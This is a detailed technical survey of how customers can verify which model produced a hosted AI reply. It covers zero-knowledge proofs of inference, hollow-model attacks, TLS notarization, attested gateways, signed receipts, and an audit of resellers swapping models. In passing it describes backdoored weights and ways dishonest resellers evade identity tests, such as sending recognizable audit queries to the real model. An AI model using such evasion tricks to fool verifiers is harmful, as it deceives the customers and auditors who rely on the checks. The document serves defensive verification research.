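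FlashProve makes the same approach practical for a much larger model, at least with short questions. The score would still apply only to those questions and settings. If the test were public, the provider might have trained the model on the answers. The weights might also contain a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a certain phrase, and the commitment would lock it in with the rest of the weights. Any update to the weights requires a new commitment, so a provider that improves its model monthly would need a new evaluation each month.

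### Hollow models

Even a proof that covers the whole reply doesn't show how much computation the provider did to produce it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li) describes how a provider could exploit this by announcing a large architecture and committing to weights that make most of the computation unnecessary. The provider then answers customers with the small model hidden inside it. Both models give the same output, so the provider can produce a valid proof that the reply came from the large one.

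A provider could inflate a model's parameter count by adding layers that have no effect. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, computes a change and adds it to its input. In the simplest case, the provider sets the last matrix in each of a layer's two main steps to zero, which makes the change zero and leaves the input unaltered. A provider could announce 80 layers, give 60 of them such weights and run only the other 20. The model would have the advertised number of parameters, but the provider would pay only about a quarter of the expected serving cost.

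The other way is to make the layers wider. If a layer's input is four copies of a shorter list of numbers, it has the same mean and variance as the short list, so the normalization step produces four identical results. The provider can arrange the weights in blocks that keep the copies identical, and then compute only one copy. A matrix four times as wide and four times as tall has 16 times as many entries, but the provider needs to multiply by only one of the original blocks.

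Gong and colleagues stress that this attack doesn't break the soundness of the proof, because the committed weights really do produce the reply. It works when the architecture is public and the weights are secret, as in their main examples, zkLLM and zkGPT. FlashProve also seems to meet these conditions if a provider uses it for a closed model. If the weights were public, anyone could look for the useless layers. The provider also has to build those layers into the model before committing to the weights, since it can't change them afterwards. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural tests might detect an exaggerated model size, but they did not study how well such tests work.

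The attack is profitable only if proofs are rare, because the prover still has to handle the whole announced architecture. If proving a reply costs 72 times as much as serving it normally, saving three quarters of the serving cost hardly matters to a provider that proves every reply. If the provider proves one reply in a thousand, the proofs add only about 7% to the normal serving cost, and it keeps most of the saving. Gong and colleagues assume the second case, in which the provider proves only the replies selected for an audit.

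The harm depends on what the customer is paying for. A firm that chose the model for its score on an independent test gets the model that was tested, whatever is inside it. But a customer who pays more because the model supposedly has 400 billion parameters is overcharged if it has fewer. Some people expect a proof to establish a model's size. Gong and colleagues quote a glossary from the hardware-wallet company Ledger, which states that the certificate includes the model's size.

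### Leaks through proofs and refusals

The limit of about 20,000 proofs, after which Sable would expose a secret model's weights, follows from the way it encodes them. The software divides the weights into columns of up to 2²³ numbers and encodes each full column as 2²⁴ symbols, with enough redundancy that any half of the symbols determine the whole column. The symbols are stored in 2²² groups of four, and every proof reveals 153 groups chosen at random. After T proofs, the expected fraction revealed is

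1 − e^(−153T / 2²²),

which reaches one half when T is about 19,000. At that point, anyone who has collected the proofs can recover the weights with ordinary linear algebra. Customers could pool their proofs, so no single customer would need to make all the requests.

Sable can also reveal one customer's data to another. A batched proof reveals some intermediate values from every sequence in the batch, and its verifier needs all the prompts and replies. Solberg therefore recommends batching only one customer's requests, unless the verifier is an auditor with the right to see them all. Under this rule, four firms with one contract each to review cannot get the saving that a single firm would get by batching four contracts.

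FlashProve's proofs hide the model's weights, but Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that proving times could leak information about them, a risk the current version does not address. A provider could release proofs on a fixed schedule, which would hide small differences in proving time but make customers wait longer.

A provider can also leak information by failing to produce a proof. Song argues that when an honest provider serves a floating-point model and proves an integer one, some replies will have no valid proof. Whether a reply has one depends on values inside the model that are supposed to be secret. An attacker with two hypotheses about those values could send many requests and see which hypothesis better predicted the failures. Song claims that any failure rate above zero allows this, given enough requests. This would violate zero knowledge in the strict sense, though it would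 reveal far less than the model's weights.

Failures also make cheating harder to recognize, because if honest providers sometimes can't prove a reply, a dishonest one can give the same excuse. Song therefore aims for a design in which an honest service fails at most once in about a million replies, even when users write prompts meant to cause failures.

Serving the integer model removes most of these failures. A Sable proof can still fail if a value inside the model falls outside the range of its number format. Solberg found no such cases in about 3.45 million tokens of ordinary test text or in 160 adversarial sequences of 4,096 tokens each. An attacker who knew the weights might find one. If the provider blamed a failed proof on an out-of-range value, the customer could check this by running the integer model on the same prompt, but only if the model were open.

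### From the mathematical proof to the program

A sound protocol protects the customer only if the verifier carries out every check. An example from Sable shows that omitting one check can let a false proof through. Sable's proofs use arithmetic modulo the prime p = 2,130,706,433, so a number larger than p is replaced by its remainder after division by p. One step of the model scales a number so that it falls within a certain range. If a dishonest prover scales 130,050 by 16,384, the true result is 2,130,739,200, which is far too large, but its remainder is 32,767, which is within the range. Sable checks the size of the number before scaling and rejects the false proof. When Solberg removed that check from the prover and the verifier, the verifier accepted the same proof.

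The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. But Help Net Security reports that the system exists in three versions: the paper, the protocol written in Lean and the code that runs. The team doesn't promise that all three agree. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and decide whether they describe the intended guarantees.

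Lean can't judge whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the proof-system company Succinct, describes this as a basic limitation of formal verification. The comparison is easy for a short mathematical theorem, but for a full cryptographic protocol a reviewer may have to check a thousand lines of Lean.

FlashProve has two verifiers. The slower one is written in Lean and comes with a proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The faster one, for everyday use, is written in C++ and has no such proof. The two agreed on every test proof. This is good evidence that the C++ verifier handles ordinary cases correctly, but weaker evidence that it would reject a forgery nobody thought to test. In an important dispute, a customer could recheck the proof with the Lean verifier.

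The prover hasn't been formally verified either, but mistakes in it are mainly a risk to the provider. A faulty prover might reveal part of the weights or fail to prove a true statement. It couldn't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, except with the negligible probability that soundness allows.

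## How TLS attestation shows where a reply came from

TLS attestation supports only S1, the statement that the provider's server sent reply y to request x. It requires no proof about the model's computation, so the provider can keep serving its ordinary floating-point model and doesn't need to know that a customer is collecting evidence. The difficulty is convincing someone who took no part in the session that S1 is true.

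### Why a recording convinces only the client

A TLS session starts with a handshake, in which the client and the server agree on secret keys. The client picks a secret number c and sends c·G, where G is a publicly known point on an elliptic curve and c·G is the sum of c copies of it. The server picks its own secret number s and sends s·G. Each side multiplies what it received by its own secret, and both arrive at the same point:

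c·(s·G) = s·(c·G).

Someone who sees only c·G and s·G can't feasibly compute this point. The client and the server derive the session keys from it.

The server also signs the handshake with the private key that belongs to its certificate, and anyone can check that signature. But the signature doesn't cover the data sent afterward. The client and server use the session keys to encrypt every message, including the request and the reply, and to attach an authentication tag, a short value that only someone with the keys can compute. A correctly tagged reply proves to the client that the server wrote it, because only the two of them have the keys and the client didn't write it.

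A third party can't rule out that the client altered a server's reply, because the client also holds the TLS session keys. Suppose a hosted model reviews a software supplier's code and lists three serious weaknesses. The supplier can delete them, encrypt the shortened text with the session keys, compute a correct authentication tag, and give its customer the result together with the server's genuine handshake signature. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) traces the problem to TLS not requiring servers to sign the data they send.

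A zero-knowledge proof about a recorded TLS session doesn't rule out forgery on its own. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2025) proposes that an AI agent prove four things about its session with a model provider: the server's certificate was valid, the session keys came from the handshake, the reply carried a correct tag, and the decrypted text matches a published hash. A forged recording could pass all four checks, because whoever runs the agent also has the keys. To prevent this, an independent party has to hold part of the key or watch the encrypted traffic.

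### Splitting the keys with a notary

In TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, a third party called a notary takes part in the TLS session and signs a commitment to the session's transcript. *DECO* (2019) describes an early version of this approach, which works with any website that uses standard TLS and needs neither the site's cooperation nor trusted hardware.

The client and the notary share the client's side of the handshake. The client picks c, the notary picks n, and the client sends the server the sum c·G + n·G, which looks like any other client's message. The point from which the session keys follow is then

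s·(c + n)·G = c·(s·G) + n·(s·G).

The client can compute the first term and the notary the second, but neither can compute the sum alone.

They still have to derive the session keys without showing each other their terms. They do this with multi-party computation (MPC), a family of methods for computing a result from several parties' secret inputs. One such method is a garbled circuit, in which the two parties write the computation as a network of logic gates. One party replaces the 0 and 1 on every wire with random labels, encrypts each gate's possible output labels under the matching input labels, and shuffles the ciphertexts. The other party has one label for each input, so it can decrypt exactly one output per gate, but it doesn't learn which bits the labels stand for. It gets the labels for its own secret input by oblivious transfer, a procedure in which a receiver takes one of two messages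 and the sender can't tell which. At the end, each party holds a share of every session key.

The client and the notary then encrypt the request together, with the notary seeing only encrypted data. When the reply arrives, they check its tag together. The client can't have forged the reply because it lacks the notary's share of the key. After the session, the client can safely receive the whole key because the notary has already recorded the encrypted reply and would notice a replacement.

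Finally, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript, and the client can choose which parts of the transcript to reveal. The supplier would hide its API key, the secret string that identifies its account, and disclose the rest. Its customer would check the notary's signature, the server's identity and the disclosed text. With *DECO*, the supplier could also keep the text private and prove only a statement about it, for example that the review ends with a certain verdict.

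This joint computation requires the client and the notary to exchange far more data than the session itself contains. In January 2026, TLSNotary (2026) gave five seconds, on a 100-megabit-per-second connection with a 25-millisecond delay, as an example of a reproducible result. TLSNotary (2026) tested version alpha.14 with a one-kilobyte request and a two-kilobyte reply, and found that on slow connections most of the time is spent uploading MPC data to the notary. Alpha.14 was 8% to 16% faster than the previous version. The project emulates limited bandwidth, delays and lost packets on Linux, and TLSNotary (2025) links to the code and raw data so that others can repeat the measurements.

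A newer version lets the client skip a slower zero-knowledge step if it discloses the entire reply, which suits model APIs. Hiding even one byte of the reply makes that step necessary. TLSNotary (2026) tested this shortcut with partly hidden requests, so the supplier could still conceal its API key while showing the whole review.

TLSNotary was not ready for production when PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that develops it, last updated its roadmap. PSE planned a 1.0 release for the second half of 2026 but had paused work on full support for TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS. A provider that stopped accepting TLS 1.2 would therefore block notarized sessions.

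### When the client and the notary collude

If the client and the notary pool their shares, they have the complete session key and can forge any reply. They don't need a session, because the notary can sign a commitment to an invented transcript. The customer would see a valid signature either way. A supplier's evidence is therefore worthless if the supplier runs the notary or if someone steals the notary's signing key.

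The customer can avoid the risk of a notary colluding with the supplier by acting as the notary, but then has to be online during the session and can't use the evidence to convince people who don't trust the customer. An independent organization acting as the notary can serve many verifiers at once. Several notaries can also split the role, so that a forger has to corrupt more than one.

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) ran the notary inside attested hardware as another safeguard. Such hardware isolates a program from the computer's owner and signs a statement identifying the program. This raised the total time for a 32-message conversation from 136 to 152 seconds, or about 12%. The notary still receives only encrypted data, so a fault in the hardware might allow a forgery but wouldn't reveal the conversation.

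### Proxies and gateways

In April 2026, TLSNotary (2026) described a faster alternative, in which the verifier forwards the encrypted traffic between the client and the server. The client does an ordinary handshake and holds all the session keys. It then proves in zero knowledge that the traffic the verifier forwarded decrypts to the text the client discloses. The client can't replace the reply later, because the verifier keeps a copy of the encrypted traffic.

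This design requires more trust in the network. The client has the keys while the session is still open, so a client that can take over the connection between the proxy and the server can insert its own reply with a correct tag. The proxy has to be sure that it reached the provider's real server. If the proxy issues evidence to others, it could also collude with the client and attest to traffic that never existed.

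TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compared the two modes on several kinds of network and cautioned that the faster one is not always the better choice. Xie and Wang's *Unearthing the Reality of zkTLS* reports much larger differences between products. In its benchmark, a notary system from the company Primus was up to ten times faster than its competitors, and Primus's proxy system was up to 145 times faster than an alternative. Primus hosts the benchmark, so an independent team should repeat it before anyone relies on the ranking.

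Unlike a proxy, a gateway in attested hardware reads the messages. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, designed one for resellers' routing services. They cite a study of 428 such routers that found some inserted malicious code into replies, some accessed credentials that the researchers had planted, and one took money from a researcher's cryptocurrency wallet.

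In this design, the reseller still handles customer accounts and billing but forwards only encrypted messages. A small program in the attested hardware decrypts each request, calls the provider over TLS and encrypts the reply for the customer. Before sending anything, the customer checks the hardware's signed statement that it is running an approved version of this program.

The customer also sends a contract that lists the acceptable providers, model names and server addresses, and specifies when the gateway may switch between them. For example, it might require the gateway to try provider A first and use provider B only if A times out. When the reply is complete, the program signs a record of every attempt, together with a hash of the reply. The customer's software rejects the record if the gateway went straight to B. In one test, Wang and Tian deleted a failed first attempt from the record,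 and the software rejected the altered record.

The record includes the expected charge. For n_i input tokens, of which n_c came from a cache, and n_o output tokens, at prices of λ_i, λ_c and λ_o per million, the charge is

[λ_i(n_i − n_c) + λ_c·n_c + λ_o·n_o] / 10⁶.

At made-up prices per million tokens of $2 for uncached input, $0.50 for cached input and $10 for output, a request with 20,000 input tokens, 5,000 of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens would cost 4.25 cents. The reseller can't inflate this amount, but the token counts come from the provider.

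Wang and Tian sent 30 live requests through a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves to a model named as gpt-5.5. Checking the hardware's attestation took 4.8 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, and setting up the encrypted session took 4.0. Both happen once per session. The median request took about 3.3 seconds, so the customer would hardly notice the extra time. Each live request used only one permitted route, and they tested switching between simulated providers.

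The customer has to trust the hardware, the approved program and the provider, but not the reseller. The reseller can still block or delay messages, and it sees a hash of each request. If it suspects that a customer sent one of two known texts, it may be able to tell which one by hashing both. Wang and Tian also state that their evidence shows only which model name the gateway requested, not which model the provider ran.

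### Measurements with hosted models

Grigor and colleagues built their system for AI agents, programs that repeatedly call a model and act on its replies. Whoever hosts an agent can change its prompts or invent its decisions. To prevent this, each agent has a public identity document that lists the model's name, the server's address, the notary's public key and the hash of a template for building requests. A verifier checks every notarized request against the template.

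TLSNotary sessions have a fixed capacity, and larger sessions take longer to set up. When the team put a whole conversation into one session, setup took 9.8 seconds and six messages exhausted the notary's capacity. The team then opened a separate session for each message and prepared the next one while the model was still answering. This cut the initial setup to 1.5 seconds and allowed 32 messages.

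The table shows the average time per message, in seconds, for 500-byte requests and one-kilobyte replies. The hardware proxy is a relay that runs in attested hardware and reads the messages, as Wang and Tian's gateway does.

| Model | Direct call | Hardware proxy | Notary, message 1 | Notary, message 32 | Increase over direct call at message 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 | 5.1 |
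| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 | 4.3 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 | 5.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 | 5.1 |

Grigor and colleagues summarize the slowdown as typically less than threefold. This holds for every model on the first message, but by the 32nd only Sonnet is still below threefold, and Ministral 3B takes almost eight times as long as a direct call. The main reason is that each new request repeats the whole conversation, so requests grow from half a kilobyte to about 47 kilobytes by message 32. An agent could summarize older messages to keep its requests short.

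The time notarization adds hardly depends on the model. A direct call to Sonnet takes six times as long as one to Ministral 3B, yet notarization adds between four and just over five seconds to the 32nd message for all five models. Single notarized calls to the two Ministral models, which have 3 and 8 billion parameters, took 2.69 and 2.93 seconds, a difference within the margin of error.

This is what the protocol's design would lead one to expect. The client and the notary process encrypted bytes, and those bytes are the same whether a small model or a huge one produced them. The added time is roughly

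setup + rate × (bytes sent + bytes received),

with no term for parameters. The time for a proof of inference, by contrast, grows with the number of active parameters. TLS attestation also uses none of the provider's GPU time.

The increase between messages 1 and 32 works out to a little under a tenth of a second per kilobyte, though some of that may be the time the model needs to read a longer prompt. A 16,000-token contract is about 64 kilobytes of English text, so notarizing its review would add roughly six seconds. Proving the same number of tokens with Sable takes nearly seven minutes for a 32-billion-parameter model. The six-second estimate is for a very fast connection between data centres, and a client on a home connection would probably wait longer.

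The amount of data a notary accepts is a tighter limit. The team's own notaries accepted 64 kilobytes in each direction, which the contract alone would fill. The public notary they tested accepted only 4 kilobytes from the client, or about two pages of text.

As a practical test, the team built a trading agent that uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide what to buy or sell. A notarized decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 through the hardware proxy. They chose the notary for these calls because a proxy would have had access to the agent's prompts and API key. They used the proxy for public market prices, which weren't secret. The extra 1.6 seconds is acceptable for an agent that trades occasionally but would rule out high-speed trading.

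### Receipts signed by the provider

A provider could make the notary unnecessary by issuing signed receipts, each containing its signature on a request, the reply and a model name. This requires the provider's cooperation, but the customer needs no MPC, and anyone with the provider's public key can check the receipt later.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a format for such receipts that fits existing APIs. The signer hashes the request and the reply, signs the two hashes together and adds the signature to the response. Many services stream a reply in small pieces, so AEX links the pieces in a chain. If H_i is the hash of piece i and its position, then

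chain_i = hash(chain_{i−1}, H_i),

and the starting value depends on the request. Anyone who changes, removes or reorders a piece changes the final value, which the provider has signed.

Resellers often alter requests or replies for legitimate reasons, such as removing personal data. AEX lets each reseller sign its own changes, so a customer can tell declared changes from secret ones. To show why the format is needed, Guan points to an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The auditors found 17 such services used across 187 research papers, and nearly 46% of the endpoints they checked failed a test of the model's identity.

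Guan sets out the limits of a receipt in a table, which in slightly simpler words reads as follows.

| AEX can prove | AEX does not prove |
|---|---|
| A trusted signer signed this particular pairing of request and output. | The reply is true. |
| A streamed output arrived in the signed order and with the signed number of pieces. | The provider used a particular version of the weights. |
| The request went through a series of changes, each signed by a trusted party. | There were no hidden prompts, private searches or server-side instructions. |
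| The final output descends from an original output through signed changes. | The customer can see every intermediate output. |
| An output that someone has tampered with doesn't match the signed hashes. | A signed change to the output was correct, reasonable or as small as possible. |

Checking a receipt took a median of 0.5 milliseconds for a simple reply and 1.5 milliseconds for a streamed reply that a reseller had altered. The cryptography therefore takes little time, but Guan used one computer and a simulated provider, so the test did not measure how a busy service would perform.

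A dishonest signer can forge a receipt without anyone's help, because it can sign anything. The customer therefore has to know who holds the signing key. If a reseller signs its own receipts, they are only as trustworthy as the reseller, even if they name a famous model.

### The statement a verifier may accept

Suppose the supplier's customer has checked a notarized session with api.example.com, a made-up address for a model provider. The customer may conclude:

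*If the notary followed the protocol, did not collude with the supplier and kept its signing key secret, then a server with a valid certificate for api.example.com received a request containing the disclosed text x and, in the same session, sent a response containing the disclosed text y.*

With a proxy, the condition must also include the proxy having reached the real server. With a gateway, the customer relies on the attested hardware and the approved program instead of a notary. A signed receipt supports the slightly different conclusion that whoever holds the provider's signing key signed x and y together.

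The supplier can hide parts of the request. For example, it might disclose the code and the question but conceal an instruction to report no serious weaknesses. The customer should insist on either seeing everything except the API key or using a fixed template like the one in Grigor and colleagues' identity documents.

The statement also omits the date and the number of reviews the supplier requested. The supplier could present last year's review of an older version of the code, or request twenty reviews and show only the most favourable one. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest adding timestamps or public random values to rule out old evidence. The customer could also choose a random number for the supplier to include in the request, which would show that the review is recent but wouldn't stop the supplier from requesting several.

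The disclosed text includes the model's name. It shows the customer that the supplier requested a model by that name and, if the response repeats the name, that the server sent it back. To conclude that the named model actually ran, the customer must assume the provider is honest.

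## What is lost when the provider is assumed honest

To get from S1 (the provider's server sent reply y to request x) to S2 (the committed weights W produced y from x), a verifier has to add a premise. Written out, the argument is:

1. The provider's server sent y in answer to x, and x names model M.
2. The provider runs M, unaltered, on every request that names M.
3. Therefore M produced y from x.

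TLS attestation supports line 1, but nothing in the transcript supports line 2, the assumption that the provider is honest. This doesn't matter if the verifier suspects only the person who handed over the transcript. But if the verifier wants to find out whether the provider swaps models, the argument is circular, because line 2 already assumes the provider is honest.

Bayes' rule gives the same result:

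odds of a swap afterwards = odds beforehand × P(valid transcript | swap) / P(valid transcript | no swap).

A server that swaps models encrypts its replies in the same way as an honest one, so the transcript is equally likely in either case and checking it doesn't change the odds of a swap. Someone who put the chance of a swap at one in ten before checking should still put it at one in ten afterwards, unless the provider names a different model in the response.

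Signed receipts also depend on the provider's honesty. Song calls a receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Grigor and colleagues assume that every outside service an agent uses, including the model's API, behaves as specified, and they leave faulty or colluding services out of scope. That is reasonable for their purpose, which is to catch misbehavior by the agent's host.

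### Four disputes

In the first dispute, an agent's operator misreports what the model answered. Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise tokens or authorize salary payments. S1 settles such a dispute, because the operator can't produce a valid transcript of a reply that the server never sent. The operator can still withhold transcripts of real replies, so an agent's users might agree in advance that a missing transcript counts against the operator.

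The second dispute concerns a reseller that swaps the model. A notary who joins the customer's session can attest only that the reseller's server sent the reply, which is not in dispute. The customer needs evidence about the reseller's session with the company that made the model. The reseller can provide it by notarizing that session, running an attested gateway or passing on a receipt signed by the model's maker. If the evidence identifies the maker's server as the source of the reply and the customer trusts the maker, the dispute is settled. A reseller that swaps models will refuse to supply this evidence, but the refusal is informative if competitors do supply it.

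If the provider itself swaps the model, S1 is true whether or not the customer's suspicion is correct, so it settles nothing.

An intruder inside the provider's servers may alter output before TLS encrypts it, and the TLS transcript will then certify the altered text. A signed receipt might reveal the change if the provider signs replies on a separate machine close to the model. The altered reply won't match the signature if the intruder has reached only the web server in front of that machine, but an intruder who reaches the signing machine defeats both the receipt and the transcript. A proof of inference that strictly checked every token would expose the change, since the committed model did not produce the altered text.

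### A code review by a named model

Suppose a supplier tells a customer that F, a closed frontier model, reviewed release 4.2 of the supplier's payment software and found no serious weakness. As evidence, the supplier hands over a notarized transcript of a session with F's provider. The request names F, contains the code and asks for a list of every serious security weakness. The reply is that there are none.

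The customer knows that the supplier did not invent the review or delete anything from it if the notary is independent, the whole instruction is disclosed, and the code matches the installed release.

The claim that F reviewed the code still depends on the provider, and the difference between two models can matter even when they are consecutive versions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in Claude Code, its coding tool, that human and automated reviewers had missed. Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to two of its models. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the surrounding code it needed, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one bug, but a provider that had served Opus 4.6 under the newer model's name would have returned a clean review of faulty code, with a valid transcript.

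Some invented numbers help to show how much the customer loses by assuming that the provider is honest. Suppose that one release in five has a serious weakness. F misses it 20% of the time and a cheaper substitute misses it 70% of the time, and neither model raises false alarms. If m is the chance that a faulty release gets a clean review, then the chance that a release with a clean review has a weakness is

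0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8).

| Situation | m | Chance of a weakness after a clean review |
|---|---|---|
| No attestation, and the supplier would invent a clean review | 100% | 20.0% |
| S1, and the provider certainly used the substitute | 70% | 14.9% |
| S1, with a 5% chance that the provider used the substitute | 22.5% | 5.3% |
| S2, so F certainly wrote the review | 20% | 4.8% |
| S2, but the supplier ran F three times and showed a clean review if it got one | 48.8% | 10.9% |

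For a customer who puts the chance of a swap at 5%, S1 does nearly all the work. It brings the risk down from 20% to 5.3%, and a proof of inference would take off only another half a percentage point. Letting the supplier pick the best of three reviews does far more damage than the small doubt about the provider, and a proof about one reply doesn't prevent that. (The last row treats the three runs as independent. They would probably miss some of the same weaknesses, which would make the damage smaller.)

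However, S1 adds almost nothing to a company's word if the company is both the supplier and the provider. For example, an AI developer might announce that its own frontier model reviewed its code. The developer runs the server, so it can make the server send any review it likes, and the transcript will show that the server sent it. The customer would need S2, but can't currently get it for a substantial review, because FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens, or roughly a hundred lines of code.

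### An audit of unofficial resellers

The 5% in the example was a guess. The best evidence on how often sellers swap models is the audit that Guan cites, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It covers "shadow APIs", the paper's term for services that sell access to closed models in regions where the official provider doesn't offer it, use their own credentials, and don't document where they send requests.

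To find such services, the team started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for those APIs' web addresses to arrive at its 17 services. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time the team wrote up its results.

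Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models at each of three popular services, labelled A, E and H. The main test, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the best match was not the model the service claimed to offer.

| Model named | Best match at A | Best match at E | Best match at H |
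|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Same | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Same |
| GPT-5-mini | Same, but distant | Same | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same, but distant | Same | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same | Same | Same |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Same, but distant | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Same | DeepSeek-Chat |

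Only six of the 11 mismatches look like a customer getting a cheaper model than the one named. In four, a small open model took the place of a larger or closed one, and in two, a reasoning model answered without its reasoning. Service A charged the official price for GPT-5 at an endpoint that matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. In the other five, the endpoint matched a close relative of the named model, sometimes a better one. A reseller would gain nothing by serving GPT-5 to people who paid for GPT-5-mini, so a few of these may be test errors.

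The GPT-5 result is also unclear. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the two endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, solved 3% of the same problems. It's hard to believe that a nine-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as GPT-5 on these problems, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score about as well as the named model on standard tests. The services may have sent only some requests to the small model, or the match may be wrong.

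Random error in the test can't explain the overall result, though. The team also tested LLMmap on six endpoints of its own, three honest and three with a substitute. It wrongly flagged the honest ones in 3% of trials and missed the substitutes in 5%, although these swaps may have been easier to recognize than real ones. At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, far below the 11 mismatches found.

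Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three services, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was 84% through the official API and about 37% through each of the resellers. The team conjectures that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning budget switched off or sharply reduced. If so, the weights were correct, and customers would have needed evidence about the settings as well.

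The 46% comes from 24 endpoints at three of the 17 services, in a market that violates the official providers' terms, so it doesn't measure how often AI companies swap models. The team excluded cloud platforms and routing services that disclose where they send requests. It also used the official APIs as the honest baseline for every comparison, so the study couldn't have caught an official provider cheating.

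Newer tests for checking resellers are very cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on models' tendency to favor certain answers when asked for an arbitrary choice, such as a random number from a list. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the distribution of answers with that of a trusted endpoint. The 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models priced, and the test detected most full swaps among 16 models. It can raise a false alarm if the reseller changes a setting without swapping the model. A reseller that recognizes the questions can also evade the test by sending them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one.

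The trusted endpoint in this test is the official provider's, so the test still assumes that the provider is honest. For open models, the auditor can avoid this assumption by running the weights to produce the reference answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this, and warns that a dishonest provider could detect unusual audit queries and answer them with the real model. Only the provider and its partners have the weights of a closed model, so an auditor has no independent reference to compare its replies with.

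### Changes by official providers

Most of what outsiders know about official providers comes from the companies' own accounts and from users who noticed something odd. The documented cases include errors as well as deliberate changes that users learned about late or not at all.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the most detailed account of a provider's errors. On 5 August 2025, a routing mistake began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse replies. A routine change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A second bug put Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies. A third sometimes removed the most likely next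 token from consideration.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't investigate until late in the month, because the complaints looked like normal variation and its own evaluations had missed the problem. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, by contrast, the routing mistake affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The honest-provider assumption can fail even when the company believes it is being honest. Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in its account points to deceit. But line 2 of the argument was false, at least for the corrupted replies, and a notarized transcript of any of them would still have been valid.

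Claude Code had three more problems in spring 2026. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waits, and explained the change in a dialog box. A bug introduced on 26 March discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in some sessions. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. It had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. According to Anthropic, the API was unaffected. The weights were correct throughout, so a proof tied only to the weights would have passed. The changes were in what Claude Code sent to the API, so a full transcript would have recorded them, though someone would have had to read it closely to notice.

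OpenAI has deliberately switched users to a model they didn't choose. In September 2025 it began testing a system that could send a ChatGPT message on a sensitive or emotional topic to a different model from the one the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison 2025). The Decoder reported that users could tell only if they asked. Paying customers objected, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* noted that they couldn't turn the system off. OpenAI had described this kind of routing in a blog post earlier that month, but it didn't notify users when it switched their model.

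Something similar happened with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that requests flagged by automated checks as possible cyber misuse may fall back to GPT-5.2. On 12 February 2026, a subscriber using the newer GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that the tool had suddenly become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging, saw that the server's response named GPT-5.2 as the model, and posted the result as *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). A statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* shows that OpenAI was still planning to add notices at that point. Codex was showing one by the end of April, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). A later OpenAI help page offers users a retry with a faster model and says that Codex won't silently switch models through that control.

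TLS attestation would have been enough to settle the Codex dispute. The request named one model and the response named another, so an attested transcript would have proved the swap to anyone. Attestation would have worked because OpenAI's server reported the swap truthfully.

None of these cases involves an official provider secretly serving a cheaper model to save money. That is only mildly reassuring, because a swap like this would be harder to notice than Thai characters in an English reply or the real model's name in a log, so we would expect fewer reports of it even if it happened.

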